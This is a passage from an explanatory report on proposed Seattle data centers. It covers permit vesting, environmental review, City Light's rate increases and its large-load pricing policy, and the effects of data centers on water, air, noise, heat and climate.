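It is harder to establish what the SoDo developer filed and when. The building may be the data center planned for 3625 First Avenue South. The April plans for that site showed four stories, but Seattle DJC's *Duwamish area data center plan doubles in size* (2026) reported in June that a project in the same part of the city had doubled in size. Doubling four stories gives eight, which is close to nine but doesn't prove that the two projects are the same.

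City Light's account from the time doesn't settle the question. South Seattle Emerald's *What AI Data Centers Could Mean for South Seattle Communities* (2026), published in mid-May, quotes a City Light representative as saying there were "no applications, no permits" for the projects under study. Either First Avenue South wasn't one of those projects, or the plans filed in April were too preliminary to count as an application.

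### How vesting protects them

The ordinance doesn't exempt new projects that were already awaiting a permit. On its own, its ban on processing and approval would stop both buildings, and GeekWire wrote in early June that it was unclear whether the freeze would apply to 301 Virginia. The buildings can continue because of state law, which a city ordinance can't override.

Washington gives developers a "vested right" to have the city judge a project under the rules in force when they file a complete application. The state's courts developed this doctrine in the 1950s, and the legislature wrote it into statute for building permits in 1987, as RCW 19.27.095. In most states, developers get this protection later, after they have a permit and have started work or spent heavily on it. In Washington it works as follows:

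1. The developer files a building permit application for a structure that the current zoning allows.
2. The city checks the application against its own list of required information.
3. If the application is valid and complete, the city must judge it under the building and zoning rules in force on the date of filing.
4. Rules that take effect after that date, including a moratorium, do not apply to it.

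The purpose is to give developers certainty by stopping a city from changing the rules after they have paid for designs. The drawback is that announcing new limits in advance invites people to file under the old ones.

Digital Realty filed on 29 May, a month after the council members' announcement and 13 days before the freeze took effect. It is unclear which application the company had completed by then. Early sketches don't normally vest a project under the state rule, but Seattle's code has long let projects that go through design review vest earlier, when the developer submits a complete application for early design guidance. If Digital Realty took that route, it wouldn't have needed finished building plans.

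Digital Realty was still working out how much power it needed when the filing became public in early June. Under the checklist the council ordered on 9 June, a land use application is incomplete without a figure for electrical capacity. If that rule had applied in May, the company might not have vested in time.

A developer who substantially changes a vested project may have to start again under the new rules. If the SoDo building is the project on First Avenue South, whether those rules apply could depend on whether the developer filed the larger version before or after 11 June. Krieg reported that the nine-story building can go ahead, which suggests that the city accepts its filing date.

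Vesting protects a project from new land use rules, but it doesn't guarantee electricity. Seattle City Light (2026) serves large data centers only once the necessary power supply and infrastructure are in place, so a developer with a valid permit could still wait years for power.

### What environmental review can still change

Vesting doesn't exempt a project from the State Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to consider environmental harm before they approve one. The vesting statute preserves a city's power to impose conditions under that act.

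The construction department first has to decide whether 301 Virginia is likely to significantly harm the environment. If not, the project can move on, possibly with conditions. If so, the city has to prepare an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the project's effects and the alternatives to it.

The city can then require the developer to reduce specific harms identified in the review, such as by installing quieter cooling equipment. To reject the project under the act, the city would need an impact statement showing significant harm that reasonable measures could not sufficiently reduce. That is hard to show for a six-story building on a downtown block, so opponents have a better chance of winning conditions or a delay than a refusal.

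350 Seattle asked its supporters to press for a delay at a public meeting in October. The construction department had scheduled the meeting by early that month, according to Seattle DJC's *Meeting on data center downtown* (2026). It probably took place on the evening of Tuesday 20 October. Krieg described it as a remote comment session at 5 p.m. on "Tuesday Oct. 17," but 17 October was a Saturday, and the story, published late in the morning on the 20th, said people would testify "Tuesday at 5pm." It is unclear how many people spoke, or whether the department has since decided to require a fuller study.

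A long study could delay construction of 301 Virginia and subject the project to new environmental policies. Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists construction as tentatively starting in 2027. Under the state's environmental rules, a city can base conditions on policies in effect when it issues either a finding of no significant harm or a draft impact statement. If the study delayed that document until well into 2027, any environmental policies for data centers that the council had formally adopted by then could apply to 301 Virginia, even though new zoning would not.

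## Would large data centers raise Seattle's electricity bills?

Large data centers would probably raise bills if they paid the same rates as other big customers, because City Light would have to buy power for them that costs more than the power it already has. In July 2026 the council adopted a rate policy to make new data centers pay the difference. Whether the policy works will depend largely on the contracts City Light signs. Bills are going up anyway, by an average of 9.5% in both 2027 and 2028, mostly for reasons other than data centers.

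### Cheap old power and expensive new power

Seattle City Light has its own hydroelectric dams, but it has historically bought 45% to 50% of the electricity it needs from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells hydropower from the Columbia River system, according to the utility's *Strategic Plan 2027-2032*.

The financial forecast for Seattle City Light's *2027-2032 Strategic Plan* gives a rough idea of how much more new supplies cost than power from Bonneville. City Light expects to pay Bonneville $177 million in 2027 for 4,544 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 3.9 cents per kWh before transmission. (A kWh is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour.) By 2032, it expects to pay $239 million a year for new wind and solar power, batteries and transmission that supply an average of 276 MW. That comes to about 9.9 cents per kWh.

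In 2023, drought and high market prices emptied the reserve that City Light keeps for dry years. Staff slides in Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026) show that the balance would have fallen to minus $30 million if the utility hadn't moved $60 million into it from operating cash. City Light now plans on below-average water, assuming a level of output from its own dams that it expects them to exceed in about seven years out of ten. It also proposed raising the reserve from $100 million to $150 million. If the reserve runs low, every customer pays a surcharge until it recovers.

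City Light expects demand to grow by 13% over ten years, and by 19% at the winter peak. It estimates that it needs nearly twice its maximum generation by 2033. Maximum generation has to grow more than demand because wind and solar farms rarely produce their maximum and may produce very little on a cold, still evening. A long-range plan that City Light presented in January therefore called for 1,002 MW of wind, 600 MW of solar and 109 MW of batteries by 2035.

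### Why bills will rise in 2027 and 2028

The increases apply to all 503,000 City Light customers, KIRO 7 reported. They will raise the average price from 13.4 cents per kWh in 2026 to 16.1 cents in 2028, and City Light expects to keep raising it through 2032. A typical household will pay about $10 a month more in 2027 and another $10 in 2028.

Some small households will see a larger percentage increase because City Light is also raising its fixed monthly charge, from $12.00 to $23.55 over the two years. Under the April proposal, the bill for an apartment with gas heat would rise from $39 to $53.

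Seattle City Light has given different explanations for its rate increases. It told customers that the causes were inflation, aging equipment and growing demand. It attributed the demand to electric vehicles and electric heating and didn't mention data centers. Its strategic plan lists data centers among several sources of growth that are "driving up the cost of providing power." When the utility's advisory panel asked in March why the increases were about twice as large as in 2025 and 2026, staff said the biggest change was in operating costs, particularly labor. Some recent labor settlements had raised pay by 20% to 35%, according to the minutes in *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026).

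The financial forecast supports the staff's explanation. Grouping its figures gives this breakdown of the money that City Light needs from customers:

| Cost, in millions of dollars | 2026 | 2028 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance | 465 | 543 | 78 |
| Purchased power, minus income from power sales | 233 | 309 | 76 |
| Debt payments, construction and cash reserves | 413 | 477 | 64 |
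| Taxes and other items | 92 | 123 | 31 |

New power resources account for only $16 million of the roughly $250 million increase, but they add $232 million a year by 2032.

The five proposed data centers can't be a significant cause of the 2027 and 2028 increases, because the forecast growth in electricity sales is far too small to include them. City Light expects sales to large customers to stay flat until 2029 and then grow slowly. By 2032, it expects to sell these customers 122 million kWh a year more than in 2026, which is what a 14 MW data center would use running at full power all year. The five proposed data centers would have used about 3,230 million kWh a year at full power.

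City Light made the forecast in December 2025, before the proposals became public, but it was already considering data centers. Its *Strategic Investments for Long-Term Reliability* (2025), from the same month, lists them with the University of Washington and the downtown steam company CenTrio as large customers whose needs would require transmission investment. In January, staff told the advisory panel that data centers made up a larger share of expected growth than in earlier forecasts. So data centers may contribute to higher bills in the 2030s, but rejecting all five projects wouldn't have canceled the increases the council adopted in July.

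Axios' *Seattle-area electricity rates are set to soar* (2026) mentioned "power-hungry data centers" among the pressures on the region's electricity prices. That reasonably describes the long-term problem, but readers could easily think it explains next year's bill.

### How one customer can raise everyone's price

This example uses round prices for illustration, not City Light's. Suppose a utility sells 9.64 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) a year, equal to Seattle's average use of 1,100 MW. Supplying this power costs the utility 10 cents per kWh, or $964 million a year.

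A data center then opens and draws a steady 100 MW, or 0.88 TWh over a year. That size is realistic, since City Light told FOX 13 Seattle that individual projects ranged from 54 to 120 MW. The utility has no cheap power left, so it has to buy more at a total cost of 14 cents per kWh, or about $123 million a year.

If everyone pays the same price, the utility has to recover $1,087 million from 10.52 TWh of sales, which raises the price to about 10.33 cents per kWh. Existing customers pay $32 million more a year, and a household that uses 634 kWh a month pays about $2 more a month. The data center also pays 10.33 cents, much less than it costs the utility to supply its power. If the data center pays 14 cents instead, other customers pay no more than they did before.

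The general rule is:

change in other customers' price = (c − p) × q ÷ Q

Here c is the cost per kWh of supplying the newcomer, p is the price per kWh it pays, q is the amount of electricity it uses and Q is the amount everyone else uses. Other customers pay more if c is higher than p and less if c is lower.

A new customer can therefore lower bills. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to pay for its dams, wires and staff however much power it sells. Suppose the utility in the example has spare power and room on its lines, so supplying the data center costs only 7 cents per kWh. If all customers paid the same price, it would fall from 10 cents to about 9.75, because the data center would help cover the fixed costs. Data centers can be good customers for a utility because they run day and night, while homes need a lot of grid capacity for a few cold evenings and leave much of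 it idle the rest of the year.

*Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025), a presentation by the economic consulting firm Brattle, draws the same distinction. Charging a newcomer the utility's average cost benefits other customers if the newcomer costs less than average to serve. Charging the newcomer its own additional cost, which economists call marginal cost, prevents costs from shifting between customers whether the newcomer costs more or less than average. LeBel, Eberle and Griffin, of the Regulatory Assistance Project, write that growth can hurt existing customers even before a utility builds anything, because the utility runs expensive power plants more often, loses more energy in its lines and faces a greater risk of outages.

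### Which case is Seattle in?

City Light says a new data center would cost more than average to serve, and the available numbers make that plausible for now. One of its example customers is a data center with a monthly bill of about $984,000 in 2026. A proposed surcharge of 0.29 cents per kWh would have added $27,335 to that bill, which implies that the data center uses about 9.4 million kWh a month, or 13 MW on average. It therefore pays about 10.4 cents per kWh, and would pay about 11.4 cents in 2027.

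If new power costs 9.9 cents, 1.5 cents of what this customer pays is left. City and state taxes take nearly 10% of City Light's revenue, or about 1.1 cents of this customer's payment, so almost nothing remains for wires, substations and staff. A steady customer also needs power when the wind isn't blowing, and that power could cost more than the 9.9-cent average. There is probably still a gap, though it may be smaller than the 4 cents in the illustration.

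Seattle's answer could change within a few years, depending on whether the price of new power rises as quickly as City Light's other costs. The 9.9 cents is a planning figure for 2032. If large customers' prices rose 9.5% a year until then, this data center would pay nearly 18 cents, and a new customer on ordinary rates might be helping to pay for the grid.

### What the July rate policy requires

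City Light was working on a policy for large customers well before the Seattle Times reported the five proposals. In June 2025, it showed its advisory panel an early version that included a definition based on peak demand. By November, it had settled on a simpler test, which covered any new or increased connection of 10 MVA or more. It then held the policy back because only one committee meeting remained that year, according to minutes in Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026).

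The November version of the policy would have applied to any kind of customer, and City Light had identified 13 customers it might affect. The utility expected the most difficulty for the University of Washington, the Port of Seattle and CenTrio, which plan to replace fossil fuels with electricity on a large scale. By April, the policy covered only data centers.

An electric car or a university's new heating system also needs power that City Light has to buy at today's prices, and the formula above applies to them as much as to a data center. Seattle spreads the cost of that added demand across all customers because it wants people to stop burning oil and gas, but it has decided not to do so for large data centers.

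The policy took effect in July and has several parts.

The 10 MVA threshold is half the moratorium's and low by national standards. According to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026), in November 2025 40% of approved US electricity price schedules for very large customers had thresholds above 20 MW, as did 79% of those still pending.

The policy applies everywhere City Light supplies power, including parts of Tukwila, Burien, SeaTac, Shoreline, Renton, Lake Forest Park, Normandy Park and unincorporated King County. A data center built in City Light's part of Tukwila would be outside Seattle's moratorium but still subject to the utility's terms.

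**Price.** Large new data centers form their own rate class and pay prices based on the marginal cost of serving them. The council made this part of the rate ordinance, Council Bill 121231, which its Parks and City Light Committee took up on 17 June, as the agenda on Seattle Channel's *2026 2027 parks and city light* (2026) shows. City Light's public descriptions of the new class say that its prices are higher than other customers' but give no figure. It is unclear whether the ordinance sets one or leaves the price to each contract. The prices that City Light proposed in April for its ordinary customers in 2027 at least give a baseline:

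| Customer class | Energy price per kWh | Monthly charge per kW of peak-period demand |
|---|---|---|
| Homes in Seattle | 14.17 cents | None |
| Large businesses (1,000–9,999 kW) | 12.66 cents peak, 6.33 cents off-peak | $5.70 |
| Large businesses on the downtown network | 13.70 cents peak, 6.85 cents off-peak | $12.16 |
| High-demand customers (10,000 kW or more) | 12.04 cents peak, 6.02 cents off-peak | $5.70 |

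The size limits come from Seattle City Light's *Time of Use Rate Coming Soon*. Without the new class, a 100 MW data center outside the downtown network would have paid the high-demand price, the lowest energy price in the table.

Under the service agreement, the customer has to pay upfront for all the new infrastructure it needs and is responsible for all related costs for the length of the contract. City Light buys the power and arranges the transmission.

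Making data centers wait in a queue for power keeps City Light from having to buy large amounts of electricity on the market at short notice, which hurt the utility in 2023. City Light doesn't expect large additions to its own supply until about 2029.

**Curtailment.** The customer must invest in saving energy and in cutting its use when demand peaks. City Light's summary doesn't specify how deep the cuts must be or how often the utility can ask for them. The cuts could be valuable because City Light has to size its grid for the coldest days. Its existing program for large customers is voluntary, and the utility hardly needed their cuts last winter because the weather was mild.

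Existing data centers keep paying their ordinary prices for the power they already use. In April, City Light proposed raising those prices in 2027 by 9.1% for high-demand customers and 7.3% for large customers on the downtown network, compared with 9.5% for homes. It said the downtown increase was smaller because of slower growth in the cost of serving that area, where prices are still higher than elsewhere.

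### What could still shift costs

Under the new policy, the developer's upfront payment protects other customers if a data center closes early. If City Light instead built a substation for the data center and recovered the cost through monthly bills, those customers would be left with the remaining debt. The cost of equipment that serves several customers is harder to divide fairly. A new transmission line might supply a data center, replace an old line and add capacity for electric cars, and City Light would have to decide how much of the cost to attribute to the data center.

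Power contracts create a larger risk because they often last 20 years. Suppose the utility in the earlier example buys power for its 100 MW customer at 10 cents per kWh. If the customer leaves and the utility can resell the power for only 6 cents, the utility loses about $35 million a year. If other customers have to cover the loss, their price goes up by about 0.36 cents per kWh, slightly more than if they had shared the cost of serving the data center.

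City Light makes data centers responsible for their costs "for the life of the contract," so the protection for other customers depends heavily on the contract's length. If City Light bought power for 20 years to serve a data center with a ten-year service agreement, the last ten years would be uncovered. The protection also depends on the company's ability to pay, and a developer may sign through a subsidiary with few assets. Utilities elsewhere commonly address these risks with minimum contract lengths, exit fees and collateral, which is money or a guarantee that the utility can claim if the customer fails to pay. Evergy, a utility in Kansas, proposed a minimum bill and an early termination fee. City Light's summary of its policy mentions none of these protections, though individual contracts may include them.

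Seattle has some protection because it needs more power anyway. If a data center left in 2032, City Light could use the power for homes and vehicles and put off buying more. In March, its staff told the advisory panel that they considered a shortage a much more serious risk than a surplus. But customers would have to pay for any loss from a surplus, because a city-owned utility has no shareholders to share it.

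Seattle's rule also leaves a gap for smaller data centers. An owner who adds 9 MVA stays below the threshold and pays the ordinary price, even if City Light has to buy new power for the expansion. Ten such expansions would add 90 MVA, almost as much as the data center in the illustration. Neighboring Tacoma bases its test on how much power a customer uses rather than on the size of the connection it requests, as Seattle does. Tacoma Power's *Schedule VLL*, in force since 2024, sets terms for customers who use an average of 10 MW or more, and allows the utility to charge some of them retroactively at Bonneville's price for new power. City Light considered a test based on demand but dropped it because almost any customer would need a bigger connection to reach the threshold.

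Under marginal-cost pricing, data centers could also end up paying less than other customers if ordinary prices rise above the cost of new power in the 2030s. They would then contribute little to the dams and wires that everyone uses. This wouldn't raise other customers' bills, but those customers would miss out on the savings that a large new customer can bring. The council could prevent this by requiring data centers to pay their marginal cost or the ordinary price, whichever is higher.

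In April, members of City Light's advisory panel, nine customers who review the utility's plans, asked staff to confirm that households were not subsidizing data centers. Staff replied that they didn't believe any customer group was subsidizing another, apart from the discount for low-income households, and that it would be unfair for large new customers to benefit from decades of investment in hydropower. The general manager of Sabey's Seattle campus has a seat on the panel, and six of the nine people who commented at the April meeting objected to that.

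### What has happened elsewhere

Data centers use 55% of the electricity in Santa Clara, California, a much larger share than they are likely to use in Seattle. Because of them, the city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, has a peak load of 714 MW even though it serves only about 131,000 residents. In a presentation on the utility, Procos (2026) reported that data centers also account for 51% of its sales. If "sales" means revenue, data centers pay about 15% less per kWh than the utility's other customers do on average. The lower rate isn't necessarily a subsidy, because delivering power to a few huge buildings costs less than delivering it to thousands of small ones.

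Santa Clara shows that a city utility can depend on data centers and still keep its prices reasonable. Its utility, Silicon Valley Power, charges far less than PG&E, the private utility that serves much of the surrounding region. But PG&E also has to pay for wildfire damage and long rural lines, so the difference doesn't show what Santa Clara's residents would pay without the data centers. The city also built up its data center business over many years, when new power was easier to find. Silicon Valley Power now expects its peak load to grow to 1,300 MW, and its prices during that growth will be a better guide for Seattle.

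Other utilities' prices have also risen for reasons besides data centers. Brattle's *Electric Industry Overview Early 2026 High Level Challenges and Solutions* (2026) attributes rising costs across the country partly to tariffs, shortages of skilled workers, and the price of copper, which has risen 40% since 2021. It also cites a forecast that wholesale power will cost 19% more within three years. City Light likewise pays 93% more for wire and cable than it did in 2020.

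Nearby utilities have also been raising prices. City Light's increases of 4.1% in 2025 and 4.8% in 2026 were smaller than those of several of its neighbors, and its staff told the panel that Puget Sound Energy and Avista, two private utilities in Washington, were proposing increases closer to City Light's own 9.5%. These increases elsewhere make it harder to blame Seattle's on a handful of local data center proposals. Data centers in general could still have contributed, because they can raise the market price of power for every utility that buys it, even those with no data centers of their own.

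### How many homes is that?

The council equates the five proposed data centers with 300,000 homes, which assumes 1.23 kilowatts (kW) per home. City Light's rule of thumb assumes about 5 kW per home, which would give about a quarter as many homes.

The council's figure matches the average American home, which uses roughly 10,800 kWh a year, or an average of 1.23 kW. KIRO 7's figure of 16,000 homes for 20 MVA is based on nearly the same ratio.

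Seattle's homes use less than that. Seattle City Light expects to sell 3,278 million kWh to households in 2026 and has 467,866 residential meters, so the average home uses about 7,000 kWh a year, or 0.8 kW. In its January presentation to the panel, the utility estimated more simply that an average of 1 MW supplies about 1,000 homes.

The 5 kW figure can't be an average. It is too high even for a typical home's share of the city's peak, because each home would be using only 4.3 kW if homes accounted for all of Seattle's peak demand of about 2,000 MW. City Light therefore probably counted each home's own peak, when the heating, oven and dryer may all be on. Engineers need that number to choose equipment for a street, but homes don't all peak at once, so using it to compare a data center with homes understates the data center's demand.

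| Basis for the comparison | kW per home | 369 MW equals | 10 MW equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Seattle home, from City Light's sales | 0.8 | 461,000 homes | 12,500 homes |
| City Light's planning rule | 1.0 | 369,000 homes | 10,000 homes |
| The council's comparison | 1.23 | 300,000 homes | 8,100 homes |
| City Light's data center policy | 5.0 | 74,000 homes | 2,000 homes |

The first row is the fairest comparison for a data center that runs at full power all year. On that basis, the five proposals would have used almost as much electricity as all the homes City Light serves. If they had run at an average of 70% of their maximum, they would have used as much as about 323,000 Seattle homes, which happens to be close to the council's figure.

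Some claims have become exaggerated as people repeated them. In June, a resident told the panel that the five data centers could need up to a third of the energy used in Washington, according to the minutes in Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026). The original figure was a third of Seattle's average electricity use.

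## What would they do to water, air, noise, heat and climate goals?

A large data center's effect on its neighbors depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat, how often its backup generators run and how close people live. Its effect on the climate depends on where City Light gets the extra electricity, and generating that electricity could release far more greenhouse gas than the building itself does.

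Local figures for checking the residents' claims are scarce. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) reports that basic information about data centers is limited, and *Getting answers about data centers and clean energy* (Noren, 2026) reports that Washington's figures on water, energy and air pollution are hard to find. The state bill that failed in March would have required operators to publish these figures every year. Lawmakers are discussing similar rules for electricity and water in 2027 (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

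### Water

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, which something has to carry out of the building. Evaporative cooling uses water for this, because water absorbs a lot of heat as it evaporates. Evaporating a liter takes about 2.45 million joules and a kWh is 3.6 million joules, so:

water evaporated per kWh of heat = 3.6 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 1.5 liters

Evaporative cooling systems need somewhat more water than they evaporate, because operators have to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind. Dry cooling blows outside air over hot coils instead and uses almost no water.

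A "closed-loop" system recirculates the same water past the servers. But the building can still evaporate water on the roof to cool that loop, so a developer's promise of closed-loop cooling means little for water use unless the outdoor equipment also cools without evaporating water.

DataBank says its Tukwila data center has used the same cooling water since it opened in 2000. The company says the building uses about 50,000 gallons a year in total, for sinks and toilets, which is half as much as a family of four uses. In South Seattle Emerald's *Inside One of 18 Data Centers Operating in Tukwila Industrial Park* (2026), Burkhard Englert, who chairs Seattle University's computer science department, said the claim was consistent with a well-built closed-loop cooling system. But he called the company's framing "legitimately informative but self-interested," because other data centers use much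 more water.

Amazon's data centers worldwide used 0.12 liters of water per kWh in 2025, according to Particle News' *Amazon discloses 2.5 billion gallons used by data centers*. Amazon says it uses outside air for about 90% of its cooling and evaporates water only in the hottest hours. The formula above gives a similar figure, 0.15 liters per kWh, if evaporation removes a tenth of the heat.

A 50 MW data center running at full power uses 438 million kWh a year. Seattle Public Utilities, the city's water utility, supplies the region with roughly 120 million gallons a day, which gives these comparisons:

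| Cooling at a 50 MW data center | Liters per kWh | Gallons a year | Average gallons a day | Share of Seattle's supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's 2025 average | 0.12 | 14 million | 38,000 | 0.03% |
| Evaporation all year | 1.5 | 174 million | 475,000 | 0.4% |

Based on DataBank's figure for a family of four, the first case would use as much water as about 140 families, and the second as much as about 1,740. If all five of the original proposals had relied entirely on evaporative cooling, they would have used about 3% of the region's supply, which is a large share for five customers.

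Annual averages don't show the harder problem of peak demand, which *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) describes. A data center that evaporates water only in hot weather may need almost none for most of the year but approach the 475,000 gallons in the second row on the hottest days. The utility has to size its pipes and pumps for those days, when everyone else is also using more water. Where a town can't supply that peak, the operator may have to use dry cooling, which is less efficient and adds to electricity demand on summer afternoons.

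Using more electricity to save water is easier in Seattle than in Phoenix. Seattle's mild weather reduces the need for cooling, and City Light's demand peaks in winter, so it has more room for extra cooling load in summer. If dry cooling added 5% to the 50 MW data center's annual electricity use, the extra power would be enough to supply about 3,100 Seattle homes, and the city would save up to 174 million gallons of water. Centeris, a data center in Puyallup, south of Seattle, already cools with air and uses water only above a certain temperature, according to *Tax Revenue & Economic Development Subgroup Findings* (2025) by the Data Center Workgroup, a Washington state advisory group.

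Drought is a reasonable worry. Sundberg noted in May that at least part of the state has had a drought in seven of the last ten years. But data centers' connection to drought is more through the electricity they use than the water they use directly. The Data Center Workgroup warned that extra demand for hydropower, especially when power is short, probably works against efforts by tribes and the state to restore fish. Amazon's water figure leaves out water used at power plants.

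The council asked Seattle Public Utilities to analyze data centers' water use, including non-potable water for cooling, by 30 October 2026. It is unclear whether the utility has delivered the analysis.

### Air pollution from backup generators

When the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running for a few seconds until diesel generators start. These generators release soot and nitrogen oxides, and operators have to run them regularly to make sure they work. *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* (Loyd, 2026) describes half-hour tests every other week in Oregon and a longer test once a year, a little over 13 hours a year in total. Operators may run the generators for up to 100 hours a year outside emergencies, and most permits set a lower limit.

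Oregon's data centers have 2,482 large generators, averaging about 2.5 MW each. A 50 MW data center would need at least 20 of that size. It would probably install more, because data centers often have backup capacity of 1.2 to 2 times their maximum demand, according to a petition to California regulators from the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) and other advocacy groups. That would mean 24 to 40 generators.

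The best local evidence on the health risk comes from Washington Department of Ecology's *Health Impact Assessment Data Center General Order* (2025). The department modeled soot from up to 21 generators, with stronger pollution controls than it would normally require, around Quincy and East Wenatchee in central Washington. It then calculated how far homes need to be from the exhaust stacks to keep the added lifetime cancer risk at or below five in a million, half the state's usual limit:

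| Hours each generator runs per year | Distance to homes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 120–180 meters |
| 75 | 200–280 meters |
| 100 | 320–400 meters |

Five in a million is a small risk. Among 10,000 people exposed at that level all their lives, the expected number of extra cancers would be 0.05. But downtown Seattle has apartments much closer than 120 meters to likely sites, and some have windows higher than a six-story building's exhaust. Weather and terrain also differ, so a Seattle project needs its own modeling. Digital Realty, the developer of 301 Virginia, has generators about 50 feet from homes at a San Francisco site, according to the petition.

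Short bursts of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, may limit generators more than cancer risk does. When Sabey applied to add 13 generators in Quincy, the modeled one-hour level was 171 micrograms per cubic meter, including 56 from background pollution, against a federal limit of 188, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Response to Comments* (2026). Background levels could be higher near a busy Seattle road, leaving less room under the limit for generator emissions.

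The Quincy case also shows that a permit doesn't guarantee the cleanest equipment. Sabey accepted a limit of 25 hours a year per generator, on average, but it didn't have to install soot filters. It estimated they would cost $316,804 per ton of soot removed, and the department generally considers anything above about $14,000 a ton unreasonable. The cost is so high partly because the engines seldom run. In Seattle, the Puget Sound Clean Air Agency handles air permits, and the city could use its planned benefits framework to ask developers for more, including limits on fossil-fuel backup.

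Northern Virginia, home to the state's largest cluster of data centers, gives some sense of the total harm. Research at Virginia Commonwealth University found that data centers account for a very small but growing share of the worst air pollution there, as Blue Virginia (2026) reported. A Washington Post analysis, cited by the advocacy group NCLCV in *Backup Generators for Data Centers Threaten Community Health*, compared the health effects of Virginia's 10,500 data center generators to those of five power plants. These findings can both be true because the region's heavy traffic also pollutes the air. At that rate, the 24 to 40 generators at one 50 MW site would do 1% to 2% as much harm as one such plant, though more of it would fall on people nearby.

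Emergency use of backup generators is harder to predict than testing. Oregon doesn't regulate it at data centers of this kind, except by requiring total emissions to stay below the threshold for a major polluter, and Loyd thinks outages could become more common as the grid comes under strain. In Seattle, a large new data center could also meet City Light's requirement to cut its grid use at peak times by switching to diesel, unless its permit or contract forbids it. It would then release exhaust on cold, still evenings, when the exhaust disperses slowly.

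Some of the most alarming national stories involve gas turbines that power data centers off the grid. These turbines run around the clock, as EESI's *Data Centers Are Hotbeds of Health Risks* explains, while backup diesel generators run only for tests and emergencies. The data centers proposed in Seattle would have drawn their everyday power from City Light, so the evidence about these turbines doesn't apply to them.

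### Noise

Neighbors are more likely to notice the cooling fans, which run day and night, than the generators. At the Tukwila industrial park, the South Seattle Emerald reporter heard no hum from the street. Inside DataBank's walled yard, which has four generators and a pumping station, the noise made conversation difficult, but it was minimal on the other side of the wall. This suggests that walls can help, but it is one person's impression from one visit to a small data center.

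A large one would have more machines. Noise from identical machines adds up as follows:

increase in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(number of machines)

Going from four generators to 24 adds about 8 decibels, which most people would hear as nearly twice as loud. Over open ground, each doubling of distance from the generators reduces the noise by about 6 decibels. Downtown, where walls reflect sound and homes may be across the street, developers would have to rely more on mufflers, barriers and quieter fans.

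Washington leaves noise regulation to local governments. Sabey planned for its Quincy building to meet the city's nighttime noise limit at the property line and the nearest homes even in a power outage, with all the generators and cooling equipment running. Seattle could require the same test, since measuring only on an ordinary afternoon would miss the loudest conditions.

### Heat

The July speaker who warned of heat islands was right that a data center heats its surroundings. One that draws 50 MW gives off almost 50 MW of heat, about as much as 33,000 portable heaters. How much that warms the neighborhood depends on how much air carries it away. It takes about 1,200 joules to warm a cubic meter of air by 1°C, so a rough estimate is:

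warming in °C = heat in watts ÷ (1,200 × wind speed × width × height)

If the heat mixes into a stream of air 500 meters wide and 100 meters high, 50 MW warms that air by about 0.3°C (0.5°F) in a light wind of 3 meters per second, and by about 0.8°C (1.5°F) at 1 meter per second. The increase would be larger closer to the exhaust, where the hot air has mixed less. The claim is therefore plausible for the blocks next to a large data center on a still summer night, but much weaker for a whole district.

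Evaporative cooling carries heat away as water vapor, which warms the air less than dry cooling does but makes it more humid. Dry cooling saves water but releases all the heat as hot air, so a ban on evaporative cooling would make the heat problem somewhat worse.

Heat measurements from big rural data center campuses need adjusting before anyone applies them to Seattle. A rural campus may draw several times as much power, and its builders often replace fields with roofs and asphalt, which would warm the ground even without servers. Satellites also measure the temperature of surfaces, including hot roofs, which can be very different from street-level air temperature. At 301 Virginia, a store building already covers the land, so most of the added heat would come from the servers. But far more people live close by, and tall buildings can slow the wind that would disperse the heat.

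The heat from data centers is also useful for much of the year. The Westin Building and the downtown data center that Bob Kettle praised already heat neighboring buildings, so reuse can work in Seattle. Water from a cooling system is usually lukewarm, so a heat pump often has to warm it further before it can heat a building. The reused heat then replaces gas or electric heating.

A 50 MW data center gives off far more heat than a few adjacent buildings could use. The energy in that heat equals the electricity use of 62,500 average Seattle homes. Using most of it would take a network of pipes under many streets, and there would still be little demand for it in July. The city's work plan lists contributions to district energy, meaning shared heating networks, among the benefits the city might seek from developers.

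### Climate

Hydropower makes up 77% of City Light's supply, according to the South Seattle Emerald, but a new data center could still increase emissions from gas plants. The amount of water in the rivers limits how much hydropower City Light can generate, so to serve a new data center it has to buy more power or sell less of its surplus to other utilities. Either way, another power plant has to make up the difference, and in the western United States that is often a gas plant.

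An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. If gas supplied all the extra power for a 50 MW data center, it would emit about 175,000 metric tons a year. If gas supplied a third, it would emit about 58,000. On-site generators emit far less, since Loyd reports that every data center in Oregon fell below the state's reporting threshold of 2,500 metric tons in 2025.

New wind and solar farms could bring the added emissions close to zero over a year, though gas plants might still supply power on windless nights. Making data centers wait until City Light has power for them helps, but that power doesn't have to come from a new renewable source. Clean projects are also in short supply, and a wind farm that serves a data center can't also replace a gas plant. The Data Center Workgroup concluded that any substantial new use of electricity makes it harder for the state to cut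 emissions.

The state's Clean Energy Transformation Act limits the damage by requiring utilities to supply carbon-neutral electricity by 2030 and entirely renewable or zero-carbon electricity by 2045. Between those dates, a utility can meet up to a fifth of the requirement by other means, such as buying renewable energy credits, so carbon-neutral electricity isn't necessarily carbon-free.

The other law caps the state's total greenhouse gas emissions and makes polluters obtain allowances. The cap covers power plants in Washington and imported electricity, and it falls by more than 10% a year from 2026 through 2030, according to the Washington Department of Ecology. In principle, a data center can't raise emissions under a fixed cap, because other polluters have to emit less to make up for any extra pollution from its power. It would make allowances scarcer and the state's climate goals more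 expensive to reach. Utilities receive free allowances based on forecasts that include data centers, which hides some of that cost from their customers. The cap also doesn't cover gas plants in other states that run more because Seattle has less surplus power to sell to those states.

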